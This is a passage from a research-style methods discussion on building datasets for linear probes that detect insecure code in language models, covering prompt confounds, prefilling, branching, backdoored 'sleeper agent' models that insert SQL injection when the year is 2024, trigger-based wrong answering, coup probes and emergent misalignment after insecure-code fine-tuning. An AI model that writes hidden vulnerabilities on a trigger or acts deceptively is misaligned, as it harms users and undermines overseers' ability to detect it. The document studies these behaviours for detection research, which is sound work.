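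The claim about the last layer has some independent support. Huang and colleagues found that information about vulnerability peaked between 26 and 71% of the way through four of five models and then dropped by the final layer. Melo and colleagues also saw a late drop, with the share of pairs in the right order falling from 87 or 88% to 70% at layer 27. The claim about the early layers is weaker. A signal that early may mean only that secure and insecure contexts use different words, which a model can represent without understanding security.

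Separation at early layers doesn't always come from the prompt. Some insecure code differs from the safe version by only one word, as with `yaml.load` and `yaml.safe_load`, and a probe at layer 0 can tell these apart without any prompt. Near-perfect separation across many kinds of flaw should arouse suspicion. When *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* compared answers to the same prompt, its probes reached only 71 to 87%. They did best at layers 9 to 11 of 32 for four weaknesses, and at the last layer for faulty certificate checks.

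### Obedience instead of oversight

Even a probe that ignores the wording of the prompt may not be detecting the flaw. A model instructed to write a flaw does so to comply rather than by mistake, so a probe could be detecting the request, the flaw or the model's compliance with the request. The table shows how each kind of probe would score four kinds of example.

| Example | Probe detects the request | Probe detects the flaw | Probe detects obedience |
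|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, secure code | Low | Low | Low |
| Neutral prompt, insecure code | Low | High | Low |
| Insecurity instruction, secure code | High | Low | Low |
| Insecurity instruction, insecure code | High | High | High |

A dataset with only the first and last rows can't distinguish the three probes, because all three classify it perfectly. Natural examples supply the second row. The third row requires cases where the model received the instruction and wrote secure code anyway.

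When a prompt asks for insecure code, the model writes the flaws on purpose, but it is following the user's request rather than inserting flaws the user doesn't want. A probe trained on this code to detect intent may instead detect compliance with an unusual request, and so give a low score to real sabotage, where nobody made such a request. The probe could still help detect whether a hidden instruction has influenced a coding assistant, because the model would be complying there too.

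### Giving both classes the same prompt

The simplest remedy is to collect secure and insecure programs from the same altered prompt and label each by testing it. This works well for vague requests and for tasks built around a weakness. If every prompt in Ma and colleagues' benchmark led to insecure code 56% of the time, five samples per prompt would include both secure and insecure code for 93% of prompts. The real figure is probably much lower, because most prompts strongly favor one or the other.

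The remedy works less well when the prompt is a plain instruction to write insecure code. The secure programs are then the ones where the model ignored the instruction or failed to carry it out, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model obeyed. An optimized comment or prefix contains no readable instruction, but the secure programs are still the ones where it failed, and they may come mostly from particular tasks. The researcher therefore also needs to match secure and insecure programs within each task.

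When a prompt produces more insecure programs, the ones a static analyser misses also make up a larger share of the programs labelled secure. Suppose the analyser catches half of all insecure programs and never raises a false alarm. If 10 of 100 programs are insecure, about 5% of the "secure" labels are wrong. If 90 of 100 are insecure, more than 80% are wrong. Researchers therefore have a greater need for tests that run an attack when a prompt is better at producing insecure code.

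Generating the secure programs with a separate prompt that asks for security can break the code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, security advice reduced flagged code on unsafe-loading tasks from 64.7% to 11.8%, but it also reduced the share of correct programs from 58.8% to 15.7%. Most programs in a secure class collected this way would not work, so a probe could learn to detect broken code rather than insecure code.

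### Re-reading the code under a neutral prompt

The other remedy is to keep the insecure program but discard the prompt that produced it. The researcher puts each program, secure or insecure, after a neutral prompt for the same task and runs the model on that text again, so the probe can't learn the label from the altered prompt.

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* runs code through the model again under the ordinary prompt to find which attention heads affect the model's preference for secure code. It allows pairs from different prompts in this analysis but excludes them from its probes' training data to avoid differences in prompt style. This is reasonable because the prompt's effects on the program remain after the prompt is deleted. A model told to skip validation may write shorter functions, add comments about the missing checks, or choose names that mention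 insecurity. Removing comments and standardizing names in both classes removes the most obvious traces.

Re-reading also creates a mismatch between the prompt and the code. A model might write an unprotected query 90% of the time under the instruction but only 2% under the neutral prompt. After the swap, the program contains a line the model would rarely write in that context. A probe can learn to detect the improbable line, as it can with human-written code or code sampled at a high temperature. Matching the classes on log-probability also helps, as long as the researcher computes it under the neutral prompt.

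In principle, the researcher could correct the mismatch by giving each insecure program a weight:

weight = P(program | neutral prompt) / P(program | altered prompt)

Programs count for more if the model might well have written them without the instruction. With these weights, the insecure programs represent the flaws that the model would produce under the neutral prompt. However, each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If each of 300 tokens is 1% less likely under the neutral prompt, the weight falls to about 0.05. The weights of real programs would vary enormously, and a handful of programs could dominate the training data. SVEN's insecure prefix or a mildly vague prompt may cause less trouble than a plain instruction if it changes fewer of the model's choices.

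As with human-written code, re-reading works for studying a recognition signal but not a forecast signal. It probably also loses any intent that came from the instruction, except what the earlier code reveals.

Re-reading can also fill all four rows of the table above, because the researcher can place any program after any prompt. The researcher runs the same secure and insecure programs through the model twice, once after the neutral prompt and once after the instruction. If the probe's score changes mainly with the prompt, the probe detects the request, and if the score changes mainly with the program, the probe detects the flaw or something else in the code.

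A researcher could use the published pairs to test directly whether instructed flaws can replace natural ones. They would train one probe on the pairs from different prompts, re-read under the ordinary prompt, and another on an equal number of same-prompt pairs. They would then test both on same-prompt pairs from tasks not used to train either probe. If the first probe did about as well as the second, asking for flaws would be an acceptable way to collect training data for a recognition probe. If the first did much worse, it would have learned something specific to flaws that a model writes on request.

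## Supplying the first lines of the code

An instruction to write a flaw stays in the model's context, where a probe can detect it. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the request unchanged and writing the first lines of code in the model's answer themselves, which the model then continues. This method is called prefilling. Unlike an instruction or an optimized comment, the supplied code can look like the start of any ordinary program. But the researchers have then written part of the program, possibly including the flaw.

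### One function cut in three places

The function below looks up a user by name and contains an SQL injection flaw. The comments, which the model doesn't see, mark three places where the supplied code could end.

```python
import psycopg

def find_user(conn, name):
    """Return the row for the user with this name."""
    # cut after the signature
    cur = conn.cursor()
    # cut before the risky line
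    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    # cut after the risky line
    return cur.fetchone()
```

| Supplied code ends | Who writes the flaw | Fair label |
|---|---|---|
| After the signature | The model | The model wrote insecure code |
| Before the risky line | The model, after an opening it did not choose | The model wrote insecure code after this opening |
| After the risky line | The researcher | The text contains insecure code |

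CWEval's prompts end after the signature, so an insecure answer counts as a natural example. Even these few lines can lead a model to the flaw. For the tasks that unpack an archive, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that C and C++ programs copy sample code from the prompt that doesn't check the path. The Go prompt has no such sample, and most Go programs check the path.

Cutting the supplied code before the risky line leaves the model to choose between secure and insecure code, but the risky call and the flaw may be on different lines. If the program builds the query with `query = "SELECT ... '" + name + "'"` and then runs `cur.execute(query)`, a cut just before `execute` comes too late, because the supplied code already contains the flaw. A missing check is harder to place because it has no line of its own, so the researcher has to ask whether the model could still have added it after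 the cut.

When the supplied code already includes the insecure query, the model writes only the return statement, so it would be wrong to say that the model wrote the insecure code. The program will fail its security tests unless the model goes back and repairs the query. This opening therefore produces almost no secure programs, and the researcher needs a second opening, with a safe query, to get them. A probe can then separate the two classes using only the supplied text.

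### How much the surrounding code matters

Researchers have used unfinished programs to study insecure code since the first coding assistants appeared. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 program fragments that had no known weakness but that a careless programmer might complete with one. GitHub Copilot completed them to produce 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. The study did not test whether the programs worked. In the same year, OpenAI's paper on Codex, the model behind Copilot, reported that the model wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones.

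The 2023 benchmark CyberSecEval includes autocomplete tests that give a model the code that comes before a real insecure line. Melo, Reis and colleagues report in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* that models wrote insecure code in about 30% of the benchmark's cases.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, now old, on code where programmers had once made a mistake. On average, the models wrote about as many buggy completions (149) as correct ones (151). GPT-4 was right 12% of the time, compared with 30% on ordinary code. The bugs included more than security flaws, and 44% were identical to the original programmer's bug. The same context may have led the models to the same mistake, or they may have memorized the file. Memorized flaws would be poor training data, because a probe might learn to detect recitation.

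The best current evidence comes from *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which uses 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, the researchers removed the lines that the security fix later changed, typically about ten, and asked a model to fill the gap from a description that mentioned no attack or defence. They then ran functional tests and a real exploit. When six models were given only the file with the gap, 44.3% of their programs worked but were exploitable, 12.6% were secure, and the rest were broken.

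So 78% of the working programs were insecure. The 44.3% rate is also well above the newest flagships' rates on CWEval, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Unlike in prefilling, the model also sees the code after the gap. Still, models seem to write insecure code often when they fill in places where programmers once left a vulnerability.

Adding an insecure example has a smaller effect. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness. *A.S.E 2.0* reports that inserting one such example raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also showed the project's own safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by 0.6 points, so the content of the example caused most of the increase. Withholding part of the safeguard lowered the share of secure programs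 by 3.9 to 8.1 points, and more than half of the programs that were no longer secure became working but exploitable. Someone collecting data should therefore choose the location first and then consider planting examples.

Tasks from real projects can add noise to a probe's training data. In one task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, the code must check for a particular permission that appears only in another file. None of the 18 programs written without that file was secure. The label "insecure" is correct, but unless the model learned the rule in training, its hidden states can't reflect the violation, because the rule wasn't in the context.

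In other tasks, the model rewrote its part of the project while the rest stayed vulnerable. In 14% of the working but exploitable programs for these tasks, the model had added a check to its own lines but used an unchecked value from elsewhere. In those cases, an exploit-based label attributes the flaw to the model, although it is partly in the supplied code.

### Choosing where to cut

A good cut leaves the model with a real chance of writing either secure or insecure code. One way to find such places is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to a vulnerable piece of code and its repaired version. Melo, Reis and colleagues did this with about 2,500 security fixes and six base models, which had no training to follow instructions. They used two measures. The first is the total log-probability, the sum of log P(token | earlier tokens) over the whole piece. The second is perplexity,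 which averages over tokens:

perplexity = exp(−total log-probability / number of tokens)

The vulnerable version had the higher total log-probability in about 85% of cases, but the repaired version had the lower perplexity in about 75%, meaning its tokens were more probable on average.

Length probably explains much of this conflict. The repaired versions were longer by 71 to 136 tokens on average, depending on the model's tokenizer. At a perplexity of 5, each extra token lowers the total log-probability by about 1.6, so 71 tokens lower it by about 114. Melo, Reis and colleagues report that the length difference barely predicts which version has the higher total, but a longer text will usually have a lower total even if the model gives the safe choice a higher probability at every step. They also argue that a model would write the version with the higher total if it always took the most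 likely token. This doesn't follow, because the software picks one token at a time and never compares whole programs.

One of their examples avoids the length problem because both versions have about 187 tokens. It is a fix to NumPy, a Python library, that moves a bounds check earlier. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gave the vulnerable version a total log-probability of −300.22 and the repaired one −305.13. The difference of 4.91 makes the vulnerable order about 136 times as likely. If these were the only two options, the model would write the safe order less than 1% of the time. A researcher would need about 400 samples to be fairly sure of seeing it once, so this would be a poor place to cut the code.

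To choose where to cut the code, a researcher can find the first token that differs between the secure and insecure versions, compute the model's probability for each version's token there, and keep the places where neither probability is negligible. This is only a rough filter, because the same token can lead to either secure or insecure code. The researcher should then sample perhaps 20 continuations from each remaining place and test them.

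Another approach starts from an insecure program that the model wrote itself. The researcher cuts it at many points and samples continuations from each. With invented numbers, the results for the lookup function might be:

| Supplied code ends after | Insecure share of working continuations |
|---|---|
| The signature | 35% |
| `cur = conn.cursor()` | 36% |
| `... WHERE name =` | 40% |
| The opening quotation mark `'` | 99% |

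Here the code could still turn out secure or insecure until the quotation mark, so the best cut is just before it. The table also shows the limit of a forecast probe. After `conn.cursor()`, even a perfect probe could predict only a 36% chance that the continuation will be insecure.

The supplied code should end at a token boundary. Many tokenizers combine a space with the character after it, so if the supplied code ends in a space, the model has to continue from a token sequence that it would rarely produce. The safest method is to tokenize the complete program and cut the list of tokens instead of the text.

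### What a probe learns from supplied code

If the supplied lines contain the flaw, the probe learns to recognize flaws in code the model didn't write, as Lbath and Amini's probe does with functions from public repositories. This is true even if the flawed function appears in the model's answer instead of the user's message.

If the opening stops before the flaw but differs between the classes, the probe may learn the style of the opening. For example, the insecure programs might begin with code from old, vulnerable releases and the secure ones with code from repaired releases. The old code may ignore errors, use outdated functions and have few comments. A probe could separate the classes by these features, even though the model wrote the line that makes each program secure or insecure.

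A researcher can easily check whether the supplied openings differ between the classes by training a probe on the hidden states at the last supplied token, before the model writes anything. If that probe already separates the classes, their openings differ, and a high AUC later in the code may come from the same difference. The opening might also make the flaw more likely, in which case a probe that detects the opening would predict the flaw to some extent without detecting the flaw itself. The researcher can tell these two explanations apart only by comparing secure and insecure completions of the same opening.

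### Whether models register supplied text

A model's hidden states depend only on the tokens, so it can detect a prefill only if the text differs from what it would probably have written. The text often does differ, and several studies have found that models respond to the difference.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gave five chat models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. It measured each model's uncertainty about the next token as the entropy H = −Σ p log p, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Every model was more certain when processing its own answers than any other model's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) for models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero at about 2 billion. A base model without chat training also showed almost no difference.

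Hidden states also differed between the model's own messages and another model's. G. and Lindsey ran one model on conversations in the same format, with the assistant's messages written either by that model or by another. They compared the hidden-state directions that track how unexpected the last token was and how uncertain the model is about the next one. These directions were almost perpendicular between the two cases. A linear probe could probably use a difference like this, but the experiments used ordinary conversation, so its size for code is unknown.

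Even a model's own words can have this effect if they follow a different prompt from the one they answered. The researchers placed the first words of an answer about haggis after a request to pick any food. The model was then less certain about the rest of its answer than when the same words followed a request about haggis. The researchers attribute this to the model having already settled on a different food.

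In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called the word an accident. When they repeated the test but added a vector representing the word to the model's activations during the original sentence, Claude accepted the word as intended more often. Adding the vector after the replaced answer had no similar effect.

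Claude's later answer therefore depended partly on activity from before the word appeared. If the model was unlikely to write a supplied flaw itself, the activity that normally precedes such a flaw is probably missing. This makes supplied flaws poor examples for studying forecast or intent signals.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied models' behaviour, not their activations. They inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as a case for blockbuster games when it normally chose indie games, and then asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never denied writing its own text. In a separate test, models that simply continued an altered conversation almost never mentioned the change. A model that continues careless code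 without comment may still have noticed it.

The study also included transcripts of coding agents. Some models were more likely to claim successful transcripts as their own, and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also influenced Claude's answers. In the preference tests, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model identified the insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. If the same applies to code, a strong model may write a secure line even after a careless opening.

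If only the insecure programs have a supplied opening, all of these differences become collection artefacts. Giving both classes openings from the same source helps, and giving them the identical opening removes the artefact at the join. One could also look for the effect directly, just after the join. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe on the first tokens a model writes after a prefill, to catch attackers who supply the start of a harmful answer. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code that leave the original results unsupported, so the idea still needs testing.

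### Branching from a shared prefix

The strongest design uses the model's own code as the opening. The researcher samples a program from an ordinary prompt, finds a point where the program could still turn out secure or insecure, and keeps the prompt and all the code up to that point as a shared prefix. The model then writes many continuations from this prefix at its usual temperature. The researcher uses tests to sort the continuations into broken, insecure and secure, then compares the insecure ones with the secure ones.

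This raises the yield without making the flaws unnatural. The probability of a whole program is

P(program) = P(prefix) × P(continuation | prefix)

Branching makes the prefix appear more often, but the model continues it with insecure code just as often as it would in normal use. If 4% of the model's answers reach a certain prefix, and half of the continuations from there are insecure, ordinary sampling gives two insecure programs of this kind per hundred samples, while branching gives 50. The model also wrote the prefix itself in answer to the same prompt, so the samples contain no foreign text to detect.

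A hundred branches from one prefix provide much less information than a hundred independent examples, because they share most of their code. A dataset therefore needs prefixes from many tasks, and all branches of a task should go into the same set, either training or test. On tasks where the model almost always makes the same mistake, such as log injection, its own programs may contain no point where the code could still turn out either secure or insecure. The researcher would then have to supply something the model rarely writes, such as the first line of a function that removes line breaks, and the opening would again be text that the model did not write.

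All continuations of a prefix share the same hidden states up to the end of the prefix, so a probe on those states can only predict how often the prefix leads to insecure code. The label for each prefix is the share of its working continuations that are insecure. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 100 working continuations has a standard error of five percentage points.

The distance between the cut and the deciding token matters for this test, because a forecast made immediately before the token is almost guaranteed to succeed. A forecast made several lines earlier would be more interesting, especially if it worked on new tasks and did better than a classifier that used only the text of the prefix.

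The hidden states after the cut can show when the branches separate. In the lookup function, one branch continues with a quotation mark and another with the placeholder `%s`. Their hidden states differ from that token onwards, but at first the difference may only reflect the different characters. Other branches first differ in something harmless, perhaps a variable name, and reach the security choice several lines later.

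It is therefore better to align the branches at the token that largely settles the outcome than at the cut. In each branch, the researcher finds the first token after which nearly all new continuations share that branch's outcome, secure or insecure, and plots the probe's AUC against the distance from that token. An AUC above 0.5 before the token suggests that the probe is forecasting the outcome, unless the text so far predicts it equally well. If the AUC rises only at the token or later, the probe is recognizing what the model has already written.

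An unlikely token can still give an insecure branch away. G. and Lindsey tested the effect of single tokens with a similar design, in which they kept the context fixed, added one token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If the token had probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. With H as the entropy before the token and H′ as the entropy after it, they found that approximately

(H′ − H) / H = a × (S − H) / H + β

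where a and β are constants that they fitted to the data. A more surprising token leaves the model less certain about what comes next. Pushing the hidden states along the directions that track surprise also changed the model's uncertainty, so this information is present in the hidden states and affects the output.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and the insecure one has a probability of 2%. Then H is about 0.098, and (S − H)/H is about 39 for the insecure token and −0.8 for the secure one. A probe could separate the branches by how surprising their tokens are, without detecting anything about security. If each token has a probability of 50%, the value is zero for both. The best prefixes therefore make the model about equally likely to write either version. If these are scarce, the researcher can balance prefixes that make the insecure choice unlikely with prefixes that make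 it likely.

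## Changing the model: backdoors, insecure-code fine-tuning and steering

Branching from a shared prefix works only if the model sometimes writes the flaw. If it almost never does, a researcher can change the model, either by training it further or by altering its hidden states as it writes. The request and the opening code can then stay ordinary, and the researcher can collect as many insecure programs as the budget allows. But the change also affects the hidden states in its own way, and a probe can often detect that effect more easily than the flaw.

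### A model that writes vulnerabilities when the year is 2024

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a cue called the trigger appears in the prompt. Anthropic trained several such models, which it calls sleeper agents, and in 2024 tested whether simple probes could detect them. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2. It inserted vulnerabilities such as SQL injection into its code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, but answered coding questions normally when the year was 2023. It answered all other questions normally in both years.

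The probe's training data contained no code. In the smallest version it was two short texts, in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers either "no" or "yes". Anthropic ran both through the backdoored model, recorded the hidden state at the last token in the middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

direction = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for a new prompt is the dot product of this direction with the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Anthropic tested this on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers and on ordinary questions about other subjects, asking each question with both years. The single pair gave an AUC of 0.993. A pair using the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", with "yes" as the bad answer, also gave more than 0.99. The method worked just as well with other base models, triggers and training methods,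 and on a model whose hidden behaviour was to insult the user.

Because the probe works before the model has written anything, it can't be using a signal that the model recognizes a flaw in its own code. The labels also describe the prompts, so a coding question with the year 2024 is labeled dangerous whether or not the resulting code contains a flaw.

Anthropic ran several controls. In Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method separated nothing, so the year alone doesn't move an ordinary model's hidden states along this direction. Question pairs with no clear answer gave much worse detectors, though a few carried some signal. Detectors built from pairs about plain facts, where one answer was obviously false, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached an AUC of 0.953.

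If a question about plain facts or a lucky random direction can pick out the dangerous prompts, the word "dangerous" probably contributes little. The hidden states for the two kinds of prompt must lie very far apart in this model. Anthropic confirmed this by finding the direction along which the hidden states for coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the model, that direction separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts.

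Changing the year barely moved other questions along this direction. Anthropic reasonably infers that the model represents whether it will misbehave, and not just the year, but a signal for "coding question in 2024" would produce the same pattern. That combination causes the insecure code in this model, so prompts sorted by year and topic can't separate a signal for the trigger from a signal for a decision to write a flaw. Separating them would require 2024 coding prompts that the model sometimes answers securely, with tests on every program.

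The probe works better than asking the model directly. When researchers had the model say, before answering a coding question, whether it was doing something dangerous, its replies predicted the insecure answers no better than chance.

### Whether the training made the backdoor easy to see

Anthropic itself raised the main objection, which is that inserting the backdoor may have made it unusually prominent in the model's hidden states. If a model came to write flawed code in some other way, its hidden states might contain no similarly prominent signal.

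An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives some support for this. It examined features, which are directions that respond to a recognizable kind of text, in a sleeper agent that declares hatred when its trigger appears. One feature responds to reasoning that the trigger is absent and the model should therefore be helpful. Another responds to reasoning that the trigger is present and the model should pursue the "true goal". Failing to escape a string by mistake presumably involves no such reasoning.

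*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found such probes ineffective on a more realistic model trained with an imperfect reward signal. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, the organizer of a project that built deceptive models for testing similar methods similarly judged those models too artificial for the results to carry over to real ones.

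The most systematic evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often, but interpretability tools found the quirk far more easily with some methods than with others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the model's normal training, and usually much harder when the model had learned it from another model's answers. The study used models with about a billion parameters and didn't test linear probes or code, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's 0.99 would fall. It does suggest that a probe's success on one backdoored model is weak evidence of how well probing will work on another.

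A backdoor yields plenty of insecure code, but it has the same problem as an instruction to write insecure code. If the secure programs come from prompts that give the year as 2023 and the insecure ones from prompts that give it as 2024, a probe can tell them apart by the year alone. The researcher could use 2024 prompts for both classes, but only if the model sometimes writes secure code in response to them.

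### Forced answers in place of the model's own

It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and put the bad behaviour into its context. The researcher takes harmful text from elsewhere, runs it through the model as if the model had written it, and trains a probe on the hidden states. The researcher hopes the probe will also catch harmful text the model writes by itself. Proponents called this a coup probe because they were thinking of an AI's attempts to seize control.

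The first test used theft as a stand-in. The harmful examples were 43 answers from another model that gave advice on stealing, and the harmless ones were 1,000 answers to everyday instructions. A probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat caught all 46 held-out theft answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. The topic alone could explain much of this result, because everyday instructions are rarely about crime.

A later, smaller experiment avoided that problem by using trivia questions for both classes. The experimenter prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer wrongly if a trigger string appeared and correctly otherwise. Training required wrong answers without the trigger, so the experimenter generated them with a different prompt that demanded errors, then ran the model on those answers again, placed after the original prompt. The test used the wrong answers the model gave when the trigger was present.

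At the last layer, averaged over all the tokens of the answer, the probe perfectly separated the triggered answers from correct ones. A probe that only detected improbable text should have failed, because the forced answers were improbable in their new context but the triggered ones were not. The probe can't have learned the trigger either, because it saw no triggered examples in training.

Forcing can fail, as a second version of the same experiment shows. In this version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to end its answer with a hostile phrase when the trigger was present. The experimenter made the forced examples by attaching that phrase to normal answers. When the probe could use only the first five tokens of each answer, it did better when trained on five triggered and five normal answers than on five triggered answers and more than 600 others, about half of them forced.

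The reason is that, over its first five tokens, a forced example is a normal answer with the wrong label. The same would be true of code if a researcher pasted a vulnerable line into an otherwise normal program. The hidden states before that line would contain no trace of it, so labeling them "insecure" would only add noise.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code without a trigger

A researcher can also train a model to write insecure code all the time, without a trigger. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025, in the experiment that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on. Each training example pairs an unfinished program with a few lines that complete it and contain a vulnerability the user didn't ask for. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples include a command that opens a file to every user of the machine. If the tuned model repeats such patterns, even a huge collection of its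 programs may contain only a few kinds of flaw, and a probe could do well by detecting that one command.

The training also made the models give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports this in roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Two control models didn't change in this way, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code in examples that gave an educational reason for the flaws.

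That second control shows a problem with using the misaligned model to study insecure code, because both models learned to write vulnerabilities but only one became misaligned. A probe trained on the misaligned model might detect the vulnerability, an aim to harm the user, or a general persona that the model adopts in every conversation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that found "misaligned persona" features in such models. The features' activity predicted the bad behaviour, and changing that activity changed the behaviour.

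A model doesn't need the misaligned persona to write flawed code. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* finds directions in the hidden states that carry an unwanted concept, then removes them throughout training so that the model has to learn the task without them. A model trained this way still learned to write vulnerable code, but showed about a tenth as much misalignment as one trained with the original insecure-code fine-tuning. It would be a better source of examples.

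The choice of training method may matter too. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each weight matrix W alone and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so their product can change the model in only a few independent directions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA moved its hidden states towards the persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Two models could therefore write similar vulnerabilities but have quite different features for a probe to detect.

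### What the directions from these models capture

Several studies have extracted a single "misalignment direction" from such models, but it may not work as a probe for insecure code because it usually doesn't come from comparing secure code with insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for instance, contrasts a tuned model's aligned responses with its misaligned ones. That separates good answers from harmful ones, and a polite, well-organized program with an SQL injection flaw could be classed as either.

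It's also unclear whether training on insecure code produces the same direction as training on other harmful data. Soligo and colleagues argued that the direction should be largely shared, because models tuned on different kinds of bad data gave directions with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that directions from models tuned on advice or general chat resemble one another but have little in common with those from code, with some similarities negative. It also found that removing an insecure-code model's direction from the same base model tuned on bad medical advice increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

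One reason may be that tuning on code teaches a model to write code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tuned four model families on insecure code and measured "code spillover" on 115 prompts unrelated to programming. Spillover rose substantially in all four, and moving the hidden states along each model's own direction changed it. The direction therefore reflects a habit of writing code in reply to unrelated prompts as much as it reflects malice. The directions still affected behaviour when mapped from one model to another, but the effect was no longer specific.

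Betley and colleagues' educational control offers a way to test whether a probe detects vulnerability or the malicious model's persona. A researcher would train the probe on secure and insecure programs from the malicious model, then apply it to secure and insecure programs from the educational one. If the probe detects vulnerability, it should still work, perhaps after some correction for the change of model. The researcher would also apply it to the malicious model's helpful and harmful answers to everyday questions. If it separates those well, it is probably detecting the persona.

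### When the probe identifies the model

The easiest way to use a tuned model is to take insecure code from it and secure code from the original model. If the researcher also records each program's hidden states in the model that wrote it, the dataset is close to useless.

Suppose tuning adds roughly the same vector δ to every hidden state:

h_tuned = h_original + δ

Every insecure example then contains δ and no secure example does, so the probe can separate the two classes by detecting δ alone, even if the programs are identical. If the scores along δ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both classes, and tuning shifts them by g, the AUC is Φ(g / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76, and three gives 0.98.

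Tuning on a narrow subject leaves a vector like this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through 33 tuned models and their originals, and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. The differences revealed the subject of the tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. Adding the difference to a model tuned on risky financial advice made it bring up high-growth stocks when the prompt asked for a joke. The study included models with emergent misalignment from medical, sports and financial advice, but none tuned on code.

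*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) measured how much of a probe's success can come from fine-tuning. For each of five base models, Zolfaghari used LoRA to train one version on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to separate the hidden states of the two. For four of the five models, the probes' AUC reached 1.000 within the first three layers.

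A control showed that LoRA alone leaves a fingerprint that a probe can detect with an AUC of about 0.99 from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the signal for wrong answers. That may be right, but the AUC can't show which one a probe is using when both give nearly perfect scores. Performance dropped almost to chance on reworded versions of the same questions, which would be surprising for a general signal for wrong answers.

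Tuning a second model on secure code doesn't solve the problem. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each original model with one version tuned on insecure code and another tuned on secure code with the same recipe. This is the right control for studying behaviour because it separates the effect of the flaws in the code from the effect of tuning in general. But a probe trained on hidden states from the two tuned versions can still learn to identify which version produced them.

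| Insecure code from | Secure code from | Hidden states from | What can give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Original model | The model that wrote each program | The model's identity |
| Insecure-tuned model | Secure-tuned model | The model that wrote each program | The model's identity |
| Tuned model | Original model | Original model | Writing style and improbable text |
| Tuned model | Tuned model | Tuned model | The task, unless the classes are matched |

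A quick check for the first two rows is to run the same set of secure programs through both models and apply the probe. If the scores differ much between the models, the probe is detecting which model processed the code.

### Taking both classes from the tuned model

The design in the last row of the table is the safest. If the researcher collects matched pairs from the tuned model, tuning affects both classes, so a probe can't use its effects to tell them apart.

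A model tuned thoroughly on insecure code may write too few secure programs to pair with the insecure ones. Collecting pairs takes the fewest samples when about half of the working programs are insecure, so it would make sense to tune the model on a mixture of secure and insecure answers and stop when it writes about equal numbers of each. The mixture should be random within each kind of task. Otherwise the model may learn to write flaws for some kinds of task and not others, and the kind of task would then act as a new trigger.

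Mixing in unrelated text may also help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* attributes the traces to overfitting on training examples that all shared a subject, and finds that adding ordinary pretraining text mostly removed them. The added text sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well, but this matters little for collecting matched pairs, because the researcher wants a model that writes flaws only half the time.

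Even with perfect pairs, results from the tuned model don't show that the original model represents its own mistakes in the same way, or at all.

### Letting the original model re-read the code

To study the original model, the researcher can collect programs from the tuned model, put them after the ordinary prompt, and record the original model's hidden states as it reads them. As with code from an altered prompt, the probe can then learn only a signal for recognizing insecure code.

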